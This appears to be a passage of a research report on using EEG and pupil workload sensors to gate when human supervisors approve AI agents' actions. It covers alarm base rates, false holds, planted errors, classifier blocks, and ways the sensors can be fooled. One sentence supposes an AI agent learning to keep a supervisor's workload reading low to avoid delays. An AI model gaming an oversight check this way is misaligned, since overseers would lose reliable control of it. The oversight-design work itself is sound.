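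The argument against forced handover applies most strongly when an approval gate returns a task to the supervisor. If the database agent stopped halfway through the migration and handed it to an overloaded supervisor, the supervisor would have to work out what the agent had already done while ten other requests waited. The agent should finish or undo the current step, then wait until the supervisor agrees to take over.

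A transfer to a colleague can begin as a suggestion and become automatic if the supervisor doesn't respond in time. A forced hold is easier to justify, because nobody has to take over and the decision stays with the supervisor. Some supervisors will want to override a hold because they don't feel overloaded, and the sensor may well be wrong. For an irreversible action, the gate could allow an override if a second person agrees.

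## How often would the gate be wrong, and what would its errors cost?

A decoder that is right 75% of the time can still be wrong about most of its alarms, because overload is probably uncommon. Suppose a supervisor is overloaded in 10% of 30-second windows, and the decoder is right 75% of the time whether or not the supervisor is overloaded. That figure matches the overall accuracy Aricò and colleagues measured in calibration. In 100 windows, the decoder would detect 7.5 of the 10 overloaded ones, miss 2.5, and raise false alarms in 22.5 of the other 90. Only a quarter of its 30 alarms would be correct.

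In general,

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

Here *p* is the share of windows with overload, *s* is the decoder's sensitivity (the share of overloaded windows it detects), and *c* is its specificity (the share of other windows in which it raises no alarm). The top of the fraction is the rate of true alarms, and the bottom adds the rate of false ones.

| Windows with overload | Accuracy in both states | Real alarms per 100 windows | False alarms per 100 windows | Share of alarms that are real |
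|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 3.75 | 23.75 | 14% |
| 10% | 75% | 7.5 | 22.5 | 25% |
| 25% | 75% | 18.75 | 18.75 | 50% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |

Aricò and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that reached 95% accuracy with about 30 seconds of EEG. Even at that accuracy, about a third of the alarms would be false.

For half the alarms to be real, false alarms must be as common as real ones, so (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) = *ps*. This gives

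*c* = 1 − *ps* / (1 − *p*).

If 10% of windows are overloaded and the gate's sensitivity is 75%, its specificity must be at least 91.7% for half of its alarms to be real. If 5% are overloaded, it must be at least 96.1%. If a stricter threshold cut false alarms from 25% to 6% of normal windows and detection from 75% to 50%, about 48% of alarms would be real at 10% overload, but the gate would miss half of the overloaded windows.

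The 10% is a guess, since none of the experiments on approvals measured how often supervisors are overloaded. The share of holds that are justified depends on the share of requests that arrive during overload, which may be higher than the share of time spent overloaded. If requests come three times as fast during overload, 25% of them arrive in that 10% of the time, and half of the holds would be justified.

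Restricting the gate to high-risk actions would reduce the number of needless holds, though these proportions would stay the same. With 200 requests a day, 10% of them during overload, a gate on every request would hold 60, 45 of them needlessly. If ten of the 200 are high-risk, a gate on only those would hold three a day, about two of them needlessly.

### The delay

The calculation so far assumes that the decoder's output describes the present moment, but a 30-second average mostly describes the recent past. If the raw score jumps from a low level *L* to a high level *H* and stays there, an average over *W* seconds reaches a threshold *θ* after

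*t* = *W* × (*θ* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*).

Detection takes half the window, or 15 seconds, when the threshold is halfway between the two levels. A smaller jump takes longer to detect. If the score rises from 0.2 to only 0.55 and the threshold is 0.48, the delay is 24 seconds.

People finish many approvals by then. Yan's participants answered up to 18 prompts in just over two minutes, or about seven seconds each. They could have approved two requests before such a gate reacted.

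The delay also lowers sensitivity. If a burst of overload lasts one minute, the average misses the first 15 seconds even with a perfect decoder. The same delay causes unnecessary holds just after the burst ends.

Waiting for a second alarm before acting would reduce false alarms but add another 30 seconds of delay. If two successive readings were independent, requiring both to show overload would raise the share of alarms that are real from 25% to 50%, but cut detection of overload from 75% to 56%. Successive EEG readings are not independent, so the actual gain would be smaller.

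For actions that can wait, a gate could avoid most of the problem by making the agent wait after an approval. Suppose the supervisor approves the deletion of the old customer records at noon, and the agent has to wait 15 seconds before deleting anything. The 30-second average at the end of that wait covers the 15 seconds before the approval and the 15 seconds after it. If that average indicates overload, the gate can cancel the approval and ask again later. Waiting does almost no harm when the action is a deletion, though it doesn't make the decoder more accurate.

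### What false alarms do to people

Collision warnings in cars illustrate the base-rate problem. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed that even a sensitive system with few false alarms per hour of safe driving can produce mostly false alarms, because collisions are rare. They warned that drivers dislike false warnings, which could make the systems less effective.

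Later experiments separate two ways people depend on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested both in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while checking a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge showed a fault in 40 of 80 trials. Some students had no help, and others had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a fault.

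One group of students had an aid that detected all 40 faults but also raised 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alarms were real. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect aid and 0.91 seconds on the same trials for students with no aid. They were also worse than the unaided group at telling faults from normal readings, and tracked the target less accurately even while the aid was silent. An aid that missed 32 of the 40 faults but never raised a false alarm harmed performance less. Each group had only about eight students, but the differences were large. The aid that made people perform worse than no aid had more than twice the illustrative gate's share of real alarms.

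The evidence from driving is more mixed. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed people dashcam videos and played beeps to warn of hazards. When every video contained a hazard and the system only missed some of them, the beeps made people respond faster. When half the videos contained no hazard and some beeps were false, a new group of 48 drivers gained nothing from the warnings, even when 80% of the beeps were real. The drivers already spotted most hazards without help, which left little room for improvement. Song and Wolfe also cite simulator experiments in which drivers braked sooner with warnings despite a false-alarm rate above 20%. Several of the experiments in which drivers tolerated false alarms had eight or fewer false alarms per session, whereas Song and Wolfe's drivers heard 20 or 50. People may therefore tolerate a gate that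 needlessly holds two requests a day but not one that needlessly holds 45.

In some workplaces, most alarms are false or unimportant. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports that 80 to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically unimportant, and that staff respond slowly, silence the alarms or disable them. *Cry Wolf* (2020) gives a false-alarm rate above 95% for many systems that detect network intrusions.

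Unlike these alarms, a forced hold works even if the supervisor doesn't trust it. But people can still get around it by asking for an override, giving the agent standing permission, or abandoning the gate. If a second person has to agree to each override, that person will learn that three holds in four are unnecessary and may start agreeing automatically.

Claude Code users already avoid interruptions this way. Anthropic reports that 62% have used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. A supervisor who feels fine when the gate holds a request has a similar reason to be annoyed, although these users were avoiding ordinary prompts rather than false workload alarms.

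Software that judges the action instead of the person can have a low error rate. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's staff, whereas the illustrative decoder raises an alarm in 25% of normal windows. A mistaken block usually makes the agent retry once, while a mistaken hold on an approval takes up a colleague's time or delays the work.

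### The cost of a gate

Whether a gate is worth having depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose every hold sends the request to a fresh reviewer at a cost *D*. Let *E* be the extra harm to be expected, on average, when an overloaded supervisor decides instead of a fresh one. If *p* is now the share of requests that arrive during overload, the expected cost per request is

cost = *p*(1 − *s*)*E* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*D* + *psD*.

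The first term is the harm from missed overload, the second is the cost of false holds, and the third is the cost of justified ones. The extra harm is

*E* = *q* × *d* × *h*,

where *q* is the chance that a request is dangerous, *d* is the drop in the reviewer's chance of catching it, and *h* is the harm if it goes ahead.

The only available figure for *d* is a drop of 0.12, from Anthropic's testers, who caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. The other values are invented: one high-risk request in 100 is dangerous, a second review costs $5, and the decoder is the one from the first example.

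| Harm from one wrong approval | No gate | Sensor decides which requests to hold | Every high-risk request goes to a fresh reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1.20 | $1.80 | $5.00 |
| $50,000 | $6.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| $500,000 | $60.00 | $16.50 | $5.00 |

The sensor is the best choice only in the middle row. When the stakes are low, false holds do more harm than the mistakes they prevent. When the stakes are high, a sensor that misses a quarter of the overload is too risky, and it is better to send every request to a fresh reviewer.

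The base rates set the limits of this middle range. One hold in four is justified, so a hold is worthwhile only if *E* is more than four times *D*. A quiet reading is wrong in 2.5 of 70 windows, or one in 28, so once *E* exceeds 28 times *D*, a second review is worthwhile even after a quiet reading. With these numbers, the sensor is useful for actions that could cause between about $17,000 and $117,000 of harm. A decoder with 95% accuracy would widen the range for *E* to between 1.5 and 172 times *D*.

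Dixon and colleagues note that the best threshold for an alarm likewise depends on how common the event is, the cost of errors and the value of correct responses. Designers of safety alarms often simplify the problem by setting the threshold very low to miss as few events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and attributes most false alarms in safety-related work to it. For a very harmful action, the cost formula would often give a very low threshold too, but it treats the cost of a hold as fixed. If frequent false holds lead people to override half of all holds, the gate loses half of its benefit and still annoys them.

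### The most a perfect sensor could add

The table leaves out the harm from dangerous requests that even a fresh reviewer would approve, which is far larger than the harm it includes. Anthropic's testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If a wrong approval costs $50,000 and one request in 100 is dangerous, those misses cost $415 per request. Overload adds $6 per request, and the sensor saves $3 of that.

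The same figures limit how much any sensor could help. Worn-out reviewers like these would catch 5 of 100 dangerous commands. Even a perfect sensor that kept every reviewer fresh would raise this only to 17, and the other 83 would still go ahead. If only a tenth of the dangerous commands arrived when reviewers were worn out, the sensor would help them catch about one more in every 100. If real overload impairs reviewers more than 50 prompts do and reduces the catch rate to zero, the sensor could recover at most 17 percentage points with these reviewers.

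Even 12 points may be too high, because some of the testers' decline may have come from habituation, which an overload sensor would not detect.

The ceiling would be higher for reviewers who are good at the job when fresh. With the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, people refused about 76% of unsafe requests. If overload cut that to 5%, the loss would be 71 percentage points. No experiment has measured such a fall, but the comparison suggests that a company should first give its reviewers enough information to catch dangerous actions, and only then consider a sensor to protect that ability.

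### Why a quiet sensor is not permission

In the first example, a quiet reading lowers the chance that the supervisor is overloaded from 10% to 3.6%. An agent still shouldn't skip a check because of a quiet reading. The reading doesn't measure whether the action is right or whether the supervisor is able to judge it, and the supervisor may have become overloaded in the last 15 seconds.

The gate should therefore use the sensor only to add checks, and a normal reading should leave the ordinary approval rules in place. The screen should probably not show a green light for a normal reading, because the supervisor might take it as a sign that their judgement is sound.

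The signal will sometimes disappear, for example when an electrode comes loose or the supervisor looks away from the camera. UN Regulation 171, which covers car systems that steer and brake while the driver keeps watching, offers a model for handling this. The system may become active only if it can monitor whether the driver is disengaged. When it temporarily can't tell this visually, it must not steer the car out of its lane. It also must not begin a proposed manoeuvre unless the driver confirms it.

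Regulation 157, also from UNECE, covers cars that drive themselves in a lane and may ask the driver to take over. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, have each shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds. If it can monitor fewer than two signs, it must warn the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over.

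An approval gate could likewise treat a missing signal as "unknown" and handle high-risk requests as it would during overload, while low-risk actions continue under their usual rules. Anthropic's auto mode already has a comparable rule for when no user is available. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if the agent is running where nobody can be asked.

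The gate also has to detect when the signal is missing. After the software discards spoiled windows, a 30-second average could be based on only a few seconds of usable EEG. If the software kept the last good value instead, the gate could use a low workload score from before a burst of requests began. A designer could require, say, 20 usable seconds out of the last 30 and treat workload as unknown when there are fewer.

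Such a rule increases the number of holds. If the signal is missing for 20 of every 100 high-risk requests, the gate holds all 20 plus 24 of the other 80, or 44 instead of 30. For a longer failure, such as a flat battery, the company would need a fallback that works without the sensor. For example, it could set a fixed limit on how many requests each person reviews per hour and assign a fresh reviewer to anything irreversible.

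## Would other signals show better when a supervisor is needed?

Mental workload is an indirect measure of a supervisor's fitness to review a request, since people can miss a dangerous request while their workload is low. Counting the requests a supervisor has already answered gives a rough measure of this fitness without a headset. Brain activity during the decision itself, the supervisor's behaviour, or warning signs in the agent's actions might be more useful than workload for deciding when to require approval.

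### Brain signals of a wrong decision

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*, tried to detect wrong decisions before people had finished making them. Their 23 participants watched the view from a simulated drone and had up to 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or non-target. In the high-workload sessions, the researchers halved the light, and accuracy fell from 94% to 78% while the average response slowed from 0.81 to 1.40 seconds. The added workload came from poor visibility, which is quite different from a queue of requests.

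The decoder used EEG from 0.3 seconds after a marker appeared on the object to 0.1 seconds before the button press, to keep the hand movement from revealing the answer. The researchers tested it only on people whose data they had not used to train it. In dim light, it classified decisions as correct or incorrect with 61.4% accuracy.

That is a weak result. The researchers compared it with a chance level of 50%, but a decoder that labelled every decision correct would have scored 78%. Their decoder flagged 46% of the wrong decisions and 35% of the right ones, which in 100 decisions is about 10 of the 22 wrong ones and 27 of the 78 right ones. A flag raises the chance that a decision is wrong only from 22% to 28%.

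The signal looked more useful when the researchers combined people into simulated teams and used the signal to weight their votes. On tied votes in dim light, accuracy rose from 57% for teams of two to 88% for teams of 16. In good light, however, teams of eight using the same method got only about 10% of ties right. The published results don't rule out that the decoder merely favoured one of the two answers, which could explain both outcomes. Teams disagreed more often about targets than about non-targets, so such a bias could settle most ties correctly in one condition and wrongly in the other.

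People's own confidence ratings did better, settling 99.4% of ties correctly for teams of 16 in dim light. Baker and colleagues point out that the ratings arrive only after the decision, while the EEG signal arrives before it. This matters for a drone operator with two seconds to respond, but much less for an approval gate, where the supervisor can rate their confidence after clicking Approve and before the agent acts.

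However, confidence is a poor guide when an AI system has misled the person. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 17 people on a similar drone task. The marker around each object turned red or blue to show how an AI assistant had classified it, and participants knew the assistant could be wrong. The table shows the accuracy of simulated eight-person teams in dim light.

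| How the team decided | AI cue wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| EEG alone | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| EEG and stated confidence together | 63.2% | 93.3% |

When the cue was wrong, EEG alone beat the majority vote by 25.7 percentage points, although the best individual in each team did even better, averaging 82.6%. Across all trials, the gain over the majority vote was only 2 points. The researchers think the decoder worked because the visual part of the brain still responded differently to targets and non-targets about 0.27 seconds after the marker appeared, even in people who then went along with the AI. They suggest a "think again" prompt when the brain's response contradicts the person's answer.

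The 68.3% is probably too high, because the researchers applied each person's classifier to all of that person's trials, including those that had trained it. The teams also never met. The researchers formed all 24,310 teams of eight by combining recordings from the same 17 people in every possible way.

This method can recover only what the person saw, which is the larger problem for an approval gate. A supervisor who reads "python3 setup.py" without knowing what the script contains has no correct perception for a decoder to recover.

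Delaying an AI's advice may protect people from being misled by it, without the need for EEG. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared a fast AI assistant with a slower, more accurate one, again with 17 people. When the fast assistant was wrong, individuals were right 50.2% of the time and eight-person teams 74.1%, or 81.8% with EEG added. When the slow assistant was wrong, individuals were right 61.1% of the time and eight-person teams 100%, without any EEG. EEG still helped smaller teams, raising four-person accuracy from 85.9% to 92.8%. For the larger teams, slower advice improved accuracy more than EEG did, although people may also have treated the slow assistant differently because it was more accurate. An approval screen could copy this by showing the facts first and the agent's recommendation a few seconds later.

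Other researchers have tried to predict errors further ahead. *Towards pre-emptive physiological error classification within airborne environments* (2026) reports that EEG predicted the errors of nine commercial pilots up to ten seconds in advance, which would be enough time to hold a request. The best F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 88.7% in the laboratory and 82.0% in flight. But these scores come from nine people, and F1 depends on how common errors are in the test data. If half the test cases were errors, a classifier that always predicted an error would score 67%.

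EEG can also show that a person has noticed a machine's mistake. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes training a robot arm with a decoder that estimates the probability that an observer sees the arm's current action as wrong. The paper reports that the arm's success rate rose from 22% to 37% at the best setting but fell to 14% when the brain signal had the most weight. A supervisor who notices a mistake can press Reject, so this signal would mainly help someone who clicks Approve by reflex and regrets it a moment later, and a short delay with an Undo button would serve the same purpose.

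### What the supervisor does

The record of a supervisor's answers can give a gate a lot of useful information. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks check whether human approval is real by logging how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject what an agent proposes. If the log shows people accepting by reflex, they would have the bank classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help, even if its settings require approval for every important action. They have not tested this proposal.

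Approval time is the quickest of these measures. Someone who approves a 300-word request in two seconds has not read it. A long approval time is much weaker evidence that the person did read it, because they may have been doing something else. Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long a review of AI-written code was delayed and whether the reviewer approved the code. A gate should therefore time only how long the request is open on the screen.

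Even response time can mislead. In the drone task with 23 people, faster answers were more accurate overall, but on tied votes the correct answers were slower (1.55 seconds versus 1.47). When Baker and colleagues gave faster answers more weight on those ties, larger teams did worse. A better display can also make people faster without making them careless, as the redesigned one in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did.

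Changes in several measures together are more informative. Among the code reviewers, those whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points also wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with stable approval rates commented as much as before. Yu and colleagues recommend a second inspection after a long run of approvals, but long runs are common when most requests are harmless. If a careful supervisor rightly approves 97% of requests, the chance that they approve all of a given 50 in a row is 22%.

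Counting rejections also leaves out some of the ways attentive people supervise an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. A gate that counted only approvals and rejections would overlook those interruptions and treat these users as absent.

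The number of requests a supervisor has already answered is available instantly. It is also the only simple measure here directly linked to missed dangers, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. But it doesn't account for differences between people, and it can't detect a supervisor who arrives exhausted.

### Planted errors

Hsu and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to measure error detection directly. A bank would occasionally insert a wrong but harmless proposal among the real ones, record whether the reviewer catches it, and block it before it has any effect. Anthropic's experiment used a similar method.

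The result depends heavily on how obvious the planted errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. A company that planted only obvious errors would overestimate how well its supervisors catch mistakes.

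It also takes a long time to measure reliably how often a supervisor catches planted errors. At four a day, a supervisor sees 80 in 20 working days. If they catch half, the margin of error is still about 11 percentage points. The catch rate can show that someone needs training, but not that they are overloaded on a given afternoon.

A single missed error can still work as an alarm. Suppose a supervisor is overloaded 10% of the time and catches 76% of planted errors normally but only 5% when overloaded. These are the same illustrative rates as in the discussion of the gate's errors. After one miss, the probability of overload is

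(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.24) = 0.31.

That is slightly better than an alarm from the 75%-accurate EEG decoder, whose alarms were right 25% of the time. Two misses in a row would raise the probability to 64%, if the misses were otherwise independent. But a miss is a useful alarm only for supervisors who usually catch the errors. If a supervisor normally caught only 17% of them, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, one miss would raise the probability only from 10% to 11%.

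If a supervisor misses an error, a colleague should look at the next dangerous request, whether the supervisor is overloaded, habituated or unfamiliar with databases. The importance of an EEG alarm, by contrast, depends on what caused it. Planted requests also take little time. Decisions typically took 33 seconds with the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested. At that rate, four planted requests take just over two minutes a day, compared with six for a daily EEG calibration.

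### Warning signs from the agent

Signals from the agent can show that an action needs review before anyone has looked at it. The simplest is the type of action. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, from reading data to moving money and creating further agents, mainly by how hard they are to undo. They point out that an agent that works alone but can only read data may be less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

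Sorting individual actions by risk is harder. On the 125 difficult actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the guard program could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly all the safe ones to a person. A stronger language model improved its scores only slightly.

An agent could also ask for help when it is unsure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two agent systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, most likely because the second system's mistakes were easier to identify in advance. Choosing an agent whose mistakes are easier to identify could spare a supervisor about a quarter of the reviews. This approach would not help when an agent is confident but wrong, because it would not ask for help.

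Repeated blocks by a separate classifier don't depend on the agent's opinion of itself. Anthropic's *permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, confirms that auto mode pauses and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and adds that users cannot change these limits. In automated runs where nobody can answer, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. (Anthropic had earlier described such runs as ending at that point.)

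Three blocks in a row can mean that the agent is trying to get around a restriction or that the classifier is mistaken, and a person is useful in either case. Anthropic writes that repeated blocks usually happen because the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The rule can't catch dangerous actions that the classifier doesn't recognise, since those produce no blocks.

Classifiers can at least be improved. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode for two weeks with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

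The arrangement is weakest after the pause. Approving a single action switches auto mode back on. The system has detected that a person's judgement is needed, but it doesn't check whether that person is in any condition to give it. If the database agent's supervisor already has eleven requests waiting, they may approve the twelfth just to restart the agent.

### What a workload sensor could add

| Signal | What it detects | How soon | Tested on decisions? |
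|---|---|---|---|
| Workload from EEG or pupil size | Mental effort | About 2 to 30 seconds late | Not on approvals |
| EEG during the decision | A judgement that may be wrong | Before the answer | Yes, on recognising objects |
| Approval time | Requests that nobody read | At the click | Not against missed dangers |
| Requests already answered | Possible fatigue or habituation | At once | Yes, in Anthropic's experiment |
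| Planted errors | Whether the person catches mistakes | At each planted request | Yes, directly |
| Type of action, classifier blocks | Danger in what the agent is doing | Before the action runs | Yes, on dangerous commands |

The agent's signals show when a judgement is needed, and the supervisor's record shows how well they have been reviewing. A workload sensor could add information that both lack. Early in a shift, a supervisor has no record yet. They may also be busy with something the approval software can't detect, such as a phone call or a problem in another program. In those cases, a sensor could give a warning before the first bad approval, whereas a planted error gives one only after the supervisor has missed it.

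Simpler measures could fill part of this narrow role. Supervisors could tell the software when they take a call. The camera that measures their pupils could instead record whether they looked at the file path or payment amount before approving, which is more relevant to the gate than how hard they were thinking.

### A trial with and without the sensor

Researchers could first find out whether the sensor adds any information, without letting it control anything. Supervisors would wear it while they worked through requests that included planted dangerous ones. The researchers would then fit a model such as

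log-odds of a catch = *a* + *b*₁ × requests answered + *b*₂ × time on screen + *b*₃ × difficulty + *b*₄ × workload,

where difficulty is how often other people miss the same request. If adding the workload term did not improve predictions for new people and new days, there would be little reason to go further.

If it did, the next step would be to compare two gates using the same reviewers and actions. Both gates would use the type of action, the classifier's blocks and the supervisor's behaviour, but only one would also use the sensor. Reviewers would wear the headset throughout, so that any discomfort affected both conditions equally, and would not know which gate was running.

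Reviewers would remember a request they had already judged, so the researchers would divide the requests into two sets of equal difficulty. Half the reviewers would get the first set with the sensor-based gate and the second set without it, and the other half would get the reverse. Each request would then be judged both with and without the gate, and the order of the two conditions would vary across reviewers.

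Both gates would also need to hold the same number of requests and use the same amount of colleagues' time. Otherwise the sensor could appear to help only because it sent more requests for a second opinion. The main score would be the share of planted dangerous actions that the supervisor or a colleague stopped before they ran. The researchers would also count the harmless actions that each gate delayed.

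A trial like this could be fairly small if the sensor made a large difference. Suppose each reviewer saw ten planted requests in each condition, and the sensor raised the catch rate from 60% to 70%. If the improvement were similar for everyone, about 36 reviewers would give an 80% chance of detecting it. But if only one planted request in ten arrived during overload, and the sensor helped only with those, the average gain would shrink to one percentage point and the trial would need more than 3,500 reviewers. The researchers should therefore create bursts of requests and plant most of the dangerous ones inside them. They would then have to scale the result down to match how often such bursts occur in real work.

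## How could a workload sensor be misread or gamed?

Light, sleep, coffee and mood affect the same EEG and pupil signals as mental effort, so a workload sensor can be wrong even when nobody manipulates it. The most dangerous errors for an approval gate are those that make an exhausted or overloaded supervisor look calm. If the reading also affects who gets a rest or a reprimand, supervisors have a reason to manipulate it. An AI agent trained to avoid delays could also learn to keep the reading low.

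### What else changes the signals

Light can change the width of the pupil by several millimetres, while mental effort usually changes it by a fraction of a millimetre. If the database agent's supervisor switches from a dark code editor to a white spreadsheet, their pupils shrink, even if the spreadsheet takes more effort to understand. Bend and colleagues list other influences, including emotion, lack of sleep, caffeine, alcohol and some mental-health conditions. Emotion can also shift the baseline, so a supervisor who has just had an argument could give misleading readings for some time.

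Pupil size also doesn't distinguish absorption from overload. Bend and colleagues describe an experiment with the computer game Pong in which players' pupils were widest at medium difficulty, when they also reported the most enjoyment and focus. A gate could therefore classify a supervisor who is absorbed in the work and coping well as overloaded.

EEG picks up muscle activity as well as brain activity. *The theta paradox* (Kanatschnig, Berger and colleagues, 2026) notes that small movements and tension in the face and scalp show up in the beta band. Talking uses some of the same muscles, so a phone call could raise the engagement index, β / (α + θ), without any change in engagement. If theta is 4 units, alpha 8 and beta 3, the index is 0.25. One extra unit of beta from a tense jaw raises it to 0.33.

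Brain rhythms also drift during a task. Maaz, Dia and colleagues (2026), in *Non-specific increase in alpha power during a neurofeedback session targeting its downregulation*, recorded 90 people during 32 one-minute trials. Alpha and theta rose over the session, while beta stayed about the same. If alpha and theta each rose by 10% in the example above, the engagement index would fall from 0.25 to 0.23. A decoder that relied mainly on alpha would show falling workload, while one that used both alpha and theta might be less affected because the two errors would partly cancel.

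### Tired or overloaded?

The US Army tested workload and fatigue together in 11 helicopter pilots recruited to stay awake for 34 hours (Kelley, Vogl and colleagues, *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, January 2026). One withdrew partway through because of discomfort from fatigue. The pilots repeated five kinds of task: naming the colours of printed words, spotting number sequences, a memory test, the MATB and flights in a Black Hawk simulator. All except the colour task had easier and harder versions.

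| Measure | Tasks in which workload changed it (out of 4) | Tasks in which fatigue changed it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | 0 | 5 |
| Heart rate | 0 | 3 |
| Variability of heart rate | 1 | 3 |
| Alpha, parietal | 2 | 3 |
| Theta, whole scalp | 0 | 1 |
| Ratio of theta to alpha, frontal | 0 | 2 |
| Number of blinks | 1 | 2 |

Pupil size was therefore a fairly good measure of fatigue but did not measure workload. During the MATB, pupils were 0.3 to 0.4 millimetres smaller in the last two sessions than in the first two, at every level of difficulty.

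Parietal alpha fell when the work got harder and rose when the pilots got tired. Fatigue had the larger effect, at 0.335 compared with 0.118 for workload on the MATB, on a scale where 0 means no effect. Suppose a rested supervisor has 5 units of alpha during easy requests and 4 during hard ones, and the gate treats anything below 4.5 as high workload. If a sleepless night adds 1 unit, the hard requests produce 5 units, and the gate treats them as easy.

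Kelley and colleagues did not show that these measures can distinguish fatigue from workload. A decoder that combined several of them might do so, since pupil size and heart rate tracked only fatigue, but they did not report training one. They conclude that a monitoring system will need several sensors, and that researchers have not yet fully examined how specific each measure is to one state.

None of the physiological measures responded to workload in the simulator, but the study's design may partly explain this. It had few pilots and averaged the signals over whole tasks, which could hide brief responses. Bright monitors had already narrowed the pilots' pupils. The harder flights were also not very hard. In the first session, pilots rated them at 31 out of 100, compared with 22 for the easier ones. Real overload might have produced a clearer signal.

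The fatigue effects are clearer, though time of day may have contributed. On the MATB, alpha peaked in the early hours of the morning and was lower in the next session, when the pilots had been awake longer. Kelley and colleagues also cite earlier research in which alpha fell with fatigue, so a designer can't correct for fatigue just by assuming that it raises alpha.

The pilots were short of sleep, which is different from being worn out by a task. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026), a review, places mental fatigue between alertness and sleepiness and notes that breaks can reverse it. A gate would need to respond differently to overload, mental fatigue and lack of sleep. An overloaded supervisor may need ten minutes without new requests, and a mentally fatigued one may need a proper break, but one who hasn't slept should hand over to a colleague. If the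 gate waited for the sleepless supervisor's workload reading to fall, it might release everything at once because the reading had never risen.

Office conditions would make these states harder to separate. Kelley and colleagues excluded people who used nicotine or took drugs that cause drowsiness, banned caffeine for 16 hours beforehand, and adjusted the sensors during the study. A company would have to interpret readings from people who had fitted their own headsets and had just drunk coffee or taken hay fever tablets.

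### When giving up looks like calm

A low workload reading can be accurate and still be a bad sign, because someone who stops trying uses less mental effort. In the Army study's last flights, after about 32 hours awake, pilots controlled their airspeed worst in the supposedly easier condition, and the researchers saw participants nodding off. The pilots rated the workload of these flights at 49 out of 100, up from 24 for the easier flights in the first session.

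Frontal theta is ambiguous for a similar reason. Kanatschnig and colleagues cite their earlier finding that more expert volleyball players had lower theta while predicting where a pass would go, and predicted better. They also cite an experiment in which skilled golfers who were told to put less conscious effort into their putting lowered their theta during a single session and putted better. Low theta in a supervisor could likewise come from expertise, but it could also mean that the supervisor is putting in less effort by approving payments without checking the account numbers.

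The gate has to check how a queue got shorter to recognise a supervisor who has given up on it. If the supervisor read five of eleven requests carefully and approved the other six in 20 seconds, the gate should treat the drop in workload that follows as a warning, not as a reason to release more requests.

### Can people fake the readings?

A supervisor who wants to look overloaded can do another difficult task, such as counting backwards in steps of 17. The sensor would measure real effort that has nothing to do with the approval requests.

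People can also learn to change the size of their pupils. In *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback* (2023), Meissner, Bächinger and colleagues trained volunteers for three days. The volunteers imagined frightening or joyful situations to enlarge their pupils, and imagined safe, relaxing ones and concentrated on their breathing to shrink them. During each 15-second attempt, a circle on the screen showed the size of their pupils. The 27 people in the analysis controlled their pupils better than a control group that saw someone else's feedback, and they kept the skill when the circle no longer responded.

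People had some control over their pupil size without training. In a second group of 25, who used only the written suggestions, pupils were larger when people tried to enlarge them than when they tried to shrink them. The difference lasted from about 2 to 10 seconds into each attempt, so it could affect one quick approval but would have less effect on a 30-second average.

Changing brain rhythms at will appears to be harder. Maaz and colleagues used feedback to reward one group for lower alpha and another for higher alpha, while a third group got prerecorded feedback unrelated to their own brain activity. Alpha rose in all three groups, so there was no sign that people could lower it in one session. However, the researchers did not tell participants which rhythm to change, and an informed supervisor with weeks to practise might do better. Raising alpha is easier, because closing the eyes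 is usually enough.

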